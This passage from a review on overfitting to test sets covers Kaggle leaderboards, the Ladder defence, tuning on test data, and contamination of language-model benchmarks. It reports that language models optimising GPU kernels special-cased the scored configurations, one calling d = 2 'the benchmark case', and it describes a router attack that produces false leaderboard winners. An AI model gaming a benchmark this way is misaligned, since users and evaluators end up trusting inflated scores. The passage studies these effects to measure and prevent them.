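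This attack can ruin the public leaderboard without affecting the final ranking, as long as the private items stay secret. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) therefore recommends judging contestants only on test items for which they never received an accuracy score.

### Scores from 120 competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores across Kaggle to find out whether ordinary participants cause the same damage without trying. They took classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and kept only scoring methods that at least ten of these competitions used, which left 120 competitions. The selection favoured popular contests, but it did not depend on how closely the public scores matched the private ones.

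"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first took the 34 competitions scored by accuracy and plotted every submission's private score against its public score. In 33 of them, the fitted line ran close to the diagonal on which the two scores are equal. Public accuracy was therefore a good guide to private accuracy, and teams that improved on the public items improved by about the same amount on the private ones. On ImageNet, by contrast, models kept their ranking when tested on new images, but their scores dropped.

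Overfitting could still affect the leaders, whose models had the most opportunity to adapt, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10 per cent of submissions by public score. They looked most closely at the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. In two of these, the leaders' public and private scores still matched closely. In a contest for the insurer Allstate, the leaders' public scores were about one percentage point too high, at an accuracy of around 55 per cent. In a speech recognition contest, the leaders did about a point better on the private items, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

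The Allstate contest had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items. For a contest of that size, the formula for models fixed in advance allows an error of 1.1 points, and the worst-case rate for adaptive submissions, √(k/n), gives about 64 points, ignoring constants. The observed gap is close to the limit for models fixed in advance and far below the worst case.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would explain. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random split of the test items into public and private parts would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, improbably large gaps occurred more often than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10 per cent of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is consistent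 with mild overfitting.

This does not prove that overfitting was the cause. Many participants use the same software, so chance tends to affect their submissions in the same way, and one unlucky split of the data can produce thousands of unusual gaps. Very large test sets also make tiny gaps statistically significant. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one referee suggested the more precise conclusion that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists, but its extent is mild. That seems right for the accuracy competitions. The evidence is weaker for the other scoring methods, because Kaggle's public records lacked the detail Roelofs and colleagues needed to calculate margins of error.

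### The exceptions

In 29 of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about two points in either direction, with the gaps centred on zero. Roelofs and colleagues examined the other five individually. For the remaining scoring methods, they looked through the plots by eye for exceptions that departed from the diagonal. They then searched Kaggle's forums and data descriptions for a cause.

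| Scoring method | Competitions | Exceptions | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 | 5 | Non-random split (2), very small test set (3) |
| AUC (how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) | 40 | 6 | Non-random split (4), participants knew the split (1), extra test data released by mistake (1) |
| MAP@K (quality of a ranked list, such as recommendations) | 17 | 3 | Participants knew the split (3) |
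| Log loss (penalises confident mistakes, two classes) | 15 | 1 | Test in two stages with different data (1) |
| Log loss, several classes | 14 | 4 | Test in two stages (3), no separate public set (1) |

The largest gap among the accuracy competitions was in a contest to recognise floor surfaces from a robot's sensor readings. The floor sloped in some places, so the robot's orientation revealed its location. The organisers cut the recordings into shorter pieces and put different pieces in the public and private parts, so the split was no longer random. In another contest, on decoding brain recordings, the roughly 4,000 test examples came from only seven people.

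The three small test sets had between 300 and 500 items in total, and one had only 90 public items. With 90 items, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so large gaps can arise by chance. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for guarding against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

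Roelofs and colleagues set aside the 19 exceptions among the 120 competitions because their causes were mostly faults in the data or the split. This is reasonable for the question they were asking, since if the private items differ from the public ones, a gap between the scores is weak evidence that repeated use of the public items caused it. But they looked for causes only after seeing which competitions had large gaps, and they did not search the other competitions for the same faults. Some of those may have had non-random splits and still shown no gap.

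Another NeurIPS referee raised a more important objection, that splitting the brain recording contest by person was sensible because people who build such a system want it to work on someone new. A random split would have put recordings from the same people in both parts and made the system look better than it would be in use. So the 101 unexceptional competitions show that public scores stay informative under heavy use when the new data come from the same source. The exceptions are more relevant to organisations that plan to use a model on different people or in a different year. Roelofs and colleagues partly agree, concluding that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set.

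The study also did not cover changes in rank, although a referee asked for this. When many teams have almost the same public score, chance can change their ranks a lot. The study therefore supports the public leaderboard as a guide to which submissions are good, but it does not show how often the public leader won.

### A leader who fell in the Higgs boson contest

In a 2014 Kaggle contest run by physicists from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, a leader who had openly tuned to the public leaderboard lost first place. Participants received simulated particle collisions and had to pick out those in which a Higgs boson had decayed into two tau particles, as described in *The Higgs boson machine learning challenge* (Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues, 2015). According to the contest's official website, HiggsML, 1,785 teams took part. The contest is not in the sample of 120, which covered only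 five common scoring methods.

The score estimated how statistically convincing a discovery would be. If a team's selection contained s genuine Higgs events and b others, the score was close to s/√b. Teams had to choose how strict to be, because a stricter selection removes more false events but also loses genuine ones. The cut-off that looks best can depend on chance in a few events.

Lubos Motl's Team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, attribute the fall to overfitting. The team had said it "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin plot the team's score against the strictness of its selection, and the public curve has a sharp peak that the private curve lacks.

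The winner, Gabor Melis, credited careful use of nested cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, a participant trains a model on part of the training data and scores it on the rest, then repeats this with other parts held out. The nested version adds an outer round so that the data used to choose settings are not also used to judge the result. Melis had a flatter public curve than other leading participants, and his first place was secure when the organisers resampled the test data to see how much the ranking depended on chance.

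Even here, the public leaderboard was still informative, since eighth place out of 1,785 is in the top 0.5 per cent. The tuning misled people about which of the closely matched leaders was best, but it did not lift a poor entry to the top.

After the contest, the organisers published all the events with their answers. People have since reported scores well above Melis's winning 3.81, but Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think most of these are due to overfitting. A careful later study with modern software reached 3.81 again. Because no private events remain, nobody can check the higher scores the way Kaggle checked those from the contest.

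### When the private data come from later

Roelofs and colleagues left out competitions in which participants predict a quantity, such as a price or a sales figure. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) made a broader but rougher check in *Kaggle Chronicles*, comparing public and private scores across 15 years of competitions. They divided each gap by the range of public scores in that competition and found an average of about 5 to 10 per cent. If public scores ran from 40 to 90, a 5 per cent gap would be 2.5 points. This measure does not separate chance, distribution shift and overfitting. It also depends on the worst submission, since one very bad entry widens the range and makes every gap look smaller.

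In the M5 contest, participants forecast daily sales at Walmart, and the private scores covered a later period than the public ones. Sales had risen in June in earlier years, so many teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. The expected rise did not come in June 2016. In the private ranking, some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multiplier climbed thousands of places.

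Tuning and distribution shift both contributed to this failure. The multiplier matched a real trend in the public period, and it would probably have helped on the private items too if the public and private items had been split at random across the same dates. It failed because nobody could tell from the public scores whether the trend would continue.

### Why participants did so little damage

The prize may be part of the explanation. Kaggle awards prizes based on the private score, so a participant who overfits the public items risks losing money and status. Participants know about this risk. Bönisch and Losaria studied forum discussions from 418 competitions with prizes of at least $10,000 and found that the most common topic included the terms "cross validation", "public leaderboard" and "private leaderboard".

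Kaggle competitors used the public score heavily, but it was not quite their target, because the sealed score decided the final ranking. This limits how far the result applies to Goodhart's law. A school paid for its exam results has no similar reason to worry about a second exam. ImageNet researchers, however, published their scores on the familiar test pictures and faced no sealed test. Their scores also showed no severe overfitting, so fear of a private leaderboard cannot fully explain the Kaggle result.

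#### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, which came from their attempt to design a safer leaderboard. They called their design the Ladder. It works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point, and start with no record.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its score without showing it.
3. If the score beats the participant's record by more than the step, show it, rounded to the nearest step, and make it the new record.
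4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

The participant learns nothing from a small improvement or a failure, which leaves the boosting attack with little information. Out of 1,000 random lists, about 500 will score at least 50 per cent, and an ordinary leaderboard reveals which ones. Only about seven or eight will beat every list before them, even with no minimum improvement required, because each record makes the next one harder to set.

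Blum and Hardt prove the general case by counting the ways a competition could unfold. If a participant follows a fixed strategy, the next submission depends only on the feedback so far. On an ordinary leaderboard with n items, each earlier submission could receive any of n + 1 scores, so there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) versions of the k-th submission. On a Ladder with a step of one point, there can be only about 100 records, however many times the participant submits, and the feedback doesn't change between records. This leaves far fewer possible submissions, and Blum and Hardt can apply the formula for models fixed in advance to all of them at once. They prove that the error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions again matters only through a logarithm.

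They also built a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, requiring a new submission to beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. In their simulation, this version resisted a form of the attack adapted to it. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. The top ten changed by only a few places, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder puts honest participants at little disadvantage, but the replay can't show whether it would have prevented harm from overfitting, because little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

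Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard shows every score, but Blum and Hardt suggest that careful participants may behave as if it were a Ladder. If people check only whether a new model is well above their previous best, they use no more information than the Ladder would give them. The Higgs contest fits this idea, since the team that responded to small changes in its score was the one that overfitted.

Still, this is a conjecture about participants' behaviour, which Blum and Hardt did not observe. Their guarantee is also too loose to explain the small gaps on Kaggle. For 10,000 items and 10,000 submissions, the full formula gives a margin of about 17 points even with the best step size, whereas the public scores were usually within a point or two of the final scores. The guarantee can explain why the public scores did not become meaningless.

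#### Making the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues examined whether similarity between competing models helps a benchmark stay informative. They defined the similarity of two classifiers as the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average similarity was 0.85. Given their accuracies, it would have been about 0.62 if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently.

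Similarity between models limits overfitting. If two models make exactly the same mistakes, they get the same score, so choosing between them cannot inflate it. A thousand near-copies give a participant far fewer chances to find a model that scores well by luck than a thousand unrelated models do.

For a test with 50,000 pictures, Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could evaluate while being 95 per cent confident that every measured accuracy was within one point of the truth. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, gives 257,397. Taking the measured similarity into account raises this about fourfold. The number rises to about 100 million if they also assume that some pictures are so easy that every model gets them right, and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8 per cent of the pictures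 and all were wrong on 4.7 per cent, so this assumption is only roughly true.

The same pattern appeared when software searched for good network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 highest-scoring designs averaged 96.9 per cent accuracy and agreed, in the sense above, on 97.6 per cent of pictures. Independent mistakes would have given about 94 per cent. The number of models that researchers could safely test rose twelvefold, or about 34,000-fold with the further assumption.

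These multiples have only a small effect on the margin of error because the number of models appears inside a logarithm. For 10,000 models on 10,000 items, dividing the number of models by four would reduce the margin from about 2.5 points to 2.4. These figures also apply only to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can slow the growth of error when people adapt their models to feedback, for example from √(k/n) to roughly √(√k/n). But the proof needs a condition to hold for every model that a participant might have submitted under different feedback. High similarity among the submitted models is encouraging, but it does not establish that condition.

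Kaggle's photograph contest provides some direct evidence that submissions are similar. Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private items into two random halves and compared the scores of the top 50 submissions on each. In any one split, nearly all the submissions did better on the same half. Blum and Hardt attribute this to the leading models failing on roughly the same photographs. As with the MNIST digits, shared luck of this kind distorts the scores more than the ranking.

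Neither explanation is precise enough to predict how large the gaps should be, and both could be true. Under either one, overfitting would be a danger if a participant made many widely differing submissions and responded to every small change in the score. The boosting attack meets both conditions, whereas ordinary work on Kaggle usually meets neither. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that participants found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially.

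### Leaks that raise both scores

A private leaderboard can reveal tuning to the public items, but not a fault that raises public and private scores equally. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes several such faults. Sculley and his colleagues, who all work or have worked at Kaggle, write that the absence of serious overfitting surprised them. In their experience, leakage, in which the data contain a clue to the answer that would not be available in real use, is at least as important as overfitting and often harder to prevent.

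In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files one class at a time and had not reset the timestamps, so participants could work out the answers from the files' creation times. In medical image collections, a doctor may have drawn a circle around a suspicious patch of skin. A model that looks for the circle can score well on both the public and private items without learning to recognise disease. The two scores would agree, and a study like that of Roelofs and colleagues would find no problem with the contest.

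The close match in most of the 120 competitions therefore shows that participants had not merely adapted to particular test items, but not that their models could do the job the organisers had in mind. Showing that requires testing the models on data without the same clues. Sculley and colleagues report, for example, that after a contest on predicting how long RNA molecules in vaccines take to degrade, the organisers confirmed that the winning methods also worked on much longer molecules.

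In some competitions, Kaggle now has participants submit programs, which run on hidden test data without internet access. In others, the organisers collect the test data after the deadline. For the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether AI systems can fix reported software faults, they freeze the entries for three months and then test them on faults reported in the meantime. This makes it much harder for the answers to leak in advance. But later data may also differ from earlier data, as in the M5 contest, in which case a drop in the final score is not clear evidence of overfitting.

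## Experiments that push a test set until it misleads

The ImageNet and Kaggle test sets stayed informative through years of ordinary use, but perhaps only because ordinary use puts little pressure on them. Three studies from 2026 applied more pressure by tuning models directly on test data, attacking leaderboards that report several scores per model, and letting language models rewrite programs to run faster on a benchmark. The damage ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to programs that ran slower than the ones they replaced.

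### Choosing settings on the test set

Before training a neural network, researchers choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how much the network changes at each step). Textbooks recommend using a separate validation set for this, but many researchers use the test set. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library, uses the test set to choose between versions of a network. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much this practice inflates scores.

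Each run of their experiment had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random from a pool of examples, and divide the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Pick 30 hyperparameter configurations at random and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

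The gap cannot be negative, because the second model has the best test accuracy of the 30. It is zero when both rules pick the same model. Since both rules choose from the same 30 models, a lucky split or training run cannot explain the gap.

Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a simplified version of MNIST for controlled experiments. The other three test whether a model can recognise paraphrases (MRPC), logical consequences (RTE) and grammatical sentences (CoLA). In the table, noise means the standard deviation of an architecture's test accuracy across the 30 runs when the choice was made using the validation set.

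| Benchmark | Runs with no gap | Average gap, by architecture | Largest gap as a multiple of noise | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 41% | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 0.67 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 0.74 | None |
| MRPC | 13% | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 1.13 | One neighbouring pair |
| RTE | 26% | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 1.25 | None |
| CoLA | 20% | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 0.89 | One neighbouring pair |

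Tuning on the test set raised scores by a statistically significant amount for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but the increase was usually smaller than the noise. On the two image benchmarks, it was about half the noise. The ranking barely changed. The top model stayed the same on every benchmark, and the two pairs that swapped places were initially only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart.

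The extra accuracy did not carry over to new pictures. Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.16 per cent for those chosen on the validation set.

The gaps were small partly because the same configuration was often the best on both sets, so looking at the test set gained nothing. Trying more configurations made little difference. With 100 configurations and larger test sets, one MNIST-1D network still had no gap in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent before.

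The pressure was also weaker than "tuning on the test set" suggests, because random search ignores earlier scores and the 30 models therefore count as fixed in advance. For CIFAR-10's roughly 11,000 test pictures, the usual formula for that case allows an error of only about 1.8 points. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that learns from earlier results could overfit more, and that one search does not capture the effect of many groups working on a benchmark over years.

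The reassuring result about rankings holds only when researchers tune all the models in the same way. On MRPC, the leader averaged 86.23 per cent when tuned on the validation set. The runner-up averaged 85.96 when tuned that way and 87.13 when tuned on the test set, so it would have taken first place if it alone had used the test set. The runners-up on MNIST-1D and RTE would also have moved into first place this way. Comparing the gap between test-set and validation-set tuning with noise makes it look somewhat more harmless than it is, because noise can help either model, while tuning on the test set helps only the model that gets it. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report openly when they tune on the test set.

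### Leaderboards with many ways to win

Most Kaggle contests rank entries by a single score. Leaderboards for language models often report separate scores for skills such as reasoning, mathematics and translation, which users weight differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) investigated whether reporting several scores makes a test set easier to overfit.

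Blum and Hardt's explanation for reliable leaderboards is that developers respond mainly to clear new records. This depends on records being rare, which they may not be when there are many notions of "best".

Suppose a leaderboard tracks the error rates of three successive models on two tasks. The first model scores 10 and 90 per cent, the second 40 and 40, and the third 90 and 10. With equal weights, the averages are 50, 40 and 50, so the third model's developer learns only that it set no record. But for a user who cares only about the second task, the third model cuts the error rate from 40 per cent to 10. To serve both this user and one who weights the tasks equally, the leaderboard has to release information about all three models. Each release also reveals a little about the hidden test items, which a developer can use in the next submission.

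Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all its predecessors by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. With a single score, the margin keeps this length small, as the step size does on the Ladder, but when weightings can be chosen freely, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

Their main theorem concerns the size of test set that a leaderboard needs. Let d be the number of criteria and k the number of submissions, each of which may depend on earlier feedback. Let n⋆ be the smallest number of test items with which, for every benchmark with d criteria, some leaderboard can accurately report the best score so far under any weighting. For a fixed, sufficiently small error and failure probability,

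n⋆ = Θ_d(log k) for every fixed d,

n⋆ = Θ(√k) when d ≥ C log k.

Here Θ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors", the subscript means that those factors may depend on d, and C is a constant. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if nobody adapted to feedback. If the number of criteria also grows, even as slowly as that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

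The proof uses the leaderboard to answer questions about the hidden data. An attacker prepares models that each beat their predecessors under some weighting, then shifts each model's score slightly by an amount that depends on the answer to a question. The shift is smaller than the winning margin, so the new model still wins. The leaderboard then has to report the model's score, and the attacker can work out the answer from that score. Earlier research had shown that answering k such questions accurately requires about √k test items in the worst case. Allouah and Duchi also prove that naming an approximate winner without giving its score does not remove this requirement.

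The theorem describes the worst case and leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not show whether five or ten criteria are enough to cause trouble in practice. To find out, they adapted the boosting attack to stored results from four language model benchmarks:

1. Choose two good models with different strengths.
2. Create thousands of "routers", each of which decides at random which of the two models answers each question.
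3. Submit the routers and keep the ones that look promising from the feedback.
4. Build a final router that sends each question to the model chosen by most of the routers kept.

Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback on the same routers. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out questions. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, and they repeated each attack 250 times with different splits of the questions.

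| Benchmark | Criteria | Routers that drew feedback, multi-criteria | Routers that drew feedback, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,018 | 2.2 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 529 | 2.3 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 12,964 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,787 | 1.8 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | | 95% | 49% |

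No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Multi-criteria feedback gave the attacker hundreds or thousands of clues, compared with two or fewer from a single score, and it produced more false winners on every benchmark. A single score protected HELM Lite well because the random routers there almost never beat the existing record, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time on the other three benchmarks.

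Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing any feedback reduced the rate of false winners. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 67 per cent with multi-criteria feedback and 8 per cent with a single score. A larger margin can hide real improvements.

The false winners were still fairly good, since each combined two strong models. On HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank on held-out questions was between fifth and sixth against 68 real models. The attack shows that a leaderboard can put the wrong model first, which matters to a buyer who picks the leader, but not that a poor model could reach the top.

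Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development. No developer has an honest reason to submit 32,000 random routers, and real models may be too similar for developers to exploit so much feedback. But companies that build language models have strong commercial reasons to rank first.

### Programs that fit the benchmark too well

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) try to speed up kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each task had three measured configurations, such as three problem sizes, and one held-out configuration, which might be a new size, a different set of cryptographic parameters or data with a different distribution.

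In each round, a model received the best program so far and detailed results for every measured configuration, then wrote a new version. The new version replaced the previous best if it gave correct results and had a higher combined score. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on the held-out configuration. Nobody told the models to game the benchmark, and the task descriptions included a request for programs that would also work with other parameters.

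In 53 of 65 searches, the final program was at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53, or 30 per cent, it fell short of that gain on the held-out configuration or gave wrong results. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for this share is roughly 20 to 44 per cent if the searches are treated as independent. The table shows why these 16 programs failed, with an example of each cause and speeds relative to the original program.

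| Cause | Wins | Example, measured speed | Example, held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program favoured the measured configurations | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Code that never ran during the search was wrong | 2 | 36.5× | Wrong results |
| The method suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The held-out configuration had no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, a cryptographic task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration and 3 in the held-out one. In the fourth round, Opus added a fast path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for all other values.

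Such code survived because the search compared programs only on the measured configurations. A change that sped those up counted as an improvement even if it slowed everything else, and making the general code faster would not have counted.

This can happen even if no one is aiming at the benchmark. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared routine, and the new version used more of the processor's fastest memory. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, the memory overflowed, and the program ran at about a third of its original speed. Opus had not mentioned the held-out configuration in ten rounds of reasoning.

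In other cases, the models explicitly used information about the benchmark. GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut by noting that the benchmark sizes were "already known". Gallego's results therefore combine the effect of selection with the models' use of information about what would be scored.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) offers a purer case of selection, because language models produced each of its methods for finding patterns in DNA in a single attempt, with no feedback. In a pool of 114 methods, scores on a small proxy test tracked scores on a larger benchmark for most of the range, but the method with the highest proxy score was defective. Larger samples were more likely to include that method, so the benchmark score of the method selected by proxy score fell as the sample grew. In a second pool of 83 methods, with no such defective method, the benchmark score of the selected method rose and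 then levelled off. Because one method caused the whole decline, the experiment shows that selection alone can do harm, but not how often it does.

The held-out check was also vulnerable. Three task descriptions had revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four of the 37 programs that passed contained code written specially for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure, and the special code that had depended on it disappeared when the models no longer saw it. On one task, GPT-5.5's result on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because Gemini's result on the same task rose from 0.54 to 2.17, although its program had never contained such code.

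The 30 per cent figure partly reflects distribution shift as well as overfitting, because the held-out configurations deliberately differed from the measured ones, as in the Kaggle contests with non-random splits. The failures would not have affected a user who needed only the measured sizes. The experiments also used only one type of chip and usually one search per task and model.

### Why the number of attempts is a poor guide

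Ten to 15 rounds of kernel search did more harm than 30 random hyperparameter configurations. On HELM Lite, more than 32,000 routers hardly ever produced a false winner when the attacker saw only one score. Optimisation pressure on a test set therefore depends on the number of attempts, how much the optimiser learns about the test items, and whether it can build something that treats those items specially.

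Allouah and Duchi provide the most direct evidence on feedback, because they submitted the same routers under both conditions. Gallego gives a formula for how much damage feedback can do. Suppose the N test cases are a random sample, scores span a range B, and the optimiser receives k bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

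B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

Ten rounds with one yes-or-no answer each give 10 bits of feedback. Keeping the error below a tenth of the range with 95 per cent confidence would then take about 530 test cases. With the full timing results that the kernel search returned, it would take about 67,000 test cases, but each task had only three. The 67,000 figure is an upper limit, since most of the digits in a timing are useless, but it shows why three test cases could not support such detailed feedback.

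Feedback does little harm if the optimiser cannot use it. A learning rate affects the whole network, so a researcher cannot set it separately for each test image. A router, by contrast, can choose a different model for each question, and a program can contain separate code for each configuration. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues trained their networks directly on the test examples and reached 99 to 100 per cent accuracy. Choosing hyperparameters on the same examples achieved at most a tenth of that possible gain.

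The three studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate these influences. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) comes closer, because it varies the conditions for the same kind of AI agent. The agents tried to improve machine learning models on eight datasets, using a validation set they could not see. Agents told only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents shown its exact score. A second agent could largely reproduce the results from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The successful strategies were short lists of familiar choices, with little room for details that suited only the validation set.

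Bertran and colleagues then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result, and short descriptions no longer reproduced the advantage.

Evaluation noise can look like overfitting of this kind. Earlier research on AI agents in Kaggle contests found that choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) hid the answers from their agents, scored every entry on the same data, and kept a separate set for the final choice. Their agents' average percentile on the contest leaderboards rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. They conclude that unreliable scoring, not memorised data, caused the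 earlier gap.

Together, these results suggest that the ordinary test sets stayed informative partly because developers were choosing among general methods. Less detailed feedback would protect a test set further, and Bertran and colleagues' one-bit experiment suggests that honest developers would lose little by it. Neither safeguard is enough when an optimiser can write special code for a few known test cases, because even feedback that shows only which program scored higher will then favour programs that handle those cases at the expense of all others.

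## Language model benchmarks checked against fresh questions

Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with almost every release. They compete for customers and investors as well as academic credit, so a high score is worth more to them than it was to most ImageNet researchers. Their models' training data may also have included the test questions.

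Unlike ImageNet classifiers, language models learn from much of the public web, where people post, copy and discuss benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched for such questions in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training models. It classed as contaminated 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 32.6 per cent of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

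Counts of contaminated questions cannot show how much contamination raises scores. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that a training corpus may contain the question itself, a paraphrase, the document it came from or a later discussion of the benchmark, and that each can affect the score differently. A model may also memorise a question without answering it any better. To measure the inflation directly, researchers need new questions that closely match the old ones, but most benchmarks have none.

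### A second set of arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

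People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve, so that the two sets had a similar mix of short and long problems. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality review. Zhang and colleagues then removed another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers make problems harder for models.

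They also used human tests to check that the new problems matched the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems each in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones in the same amount of time. The new set was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier, which avoids the main difficulty with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

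The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems at almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves 80 per cent of the problems, chance can produce a gap of about 3 points either way, so consistent drops within a family are better evidence than a small drop in one model.

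If heavy tuning to GSM8K had produced the best scores, the top models' scores should have fallen most on fresh questions, but they fell least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of them. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and Mistral would have had little reason to protect only its largest model from contamination. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from memorising some, so the top models' small drops do not show that their scores on harder benchmarks were equally sound.

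Even the inflated scores were informative. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. The exceptions were some lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many of these did substantially worse on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their GSM8K scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark.

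#### Signs of memorisation

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract labels this figure r², which overstates the relationship. The squared correlation is 0.13, so this measure of memorisation accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks.

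Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the test text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest gaps. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

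### Whether the models change places

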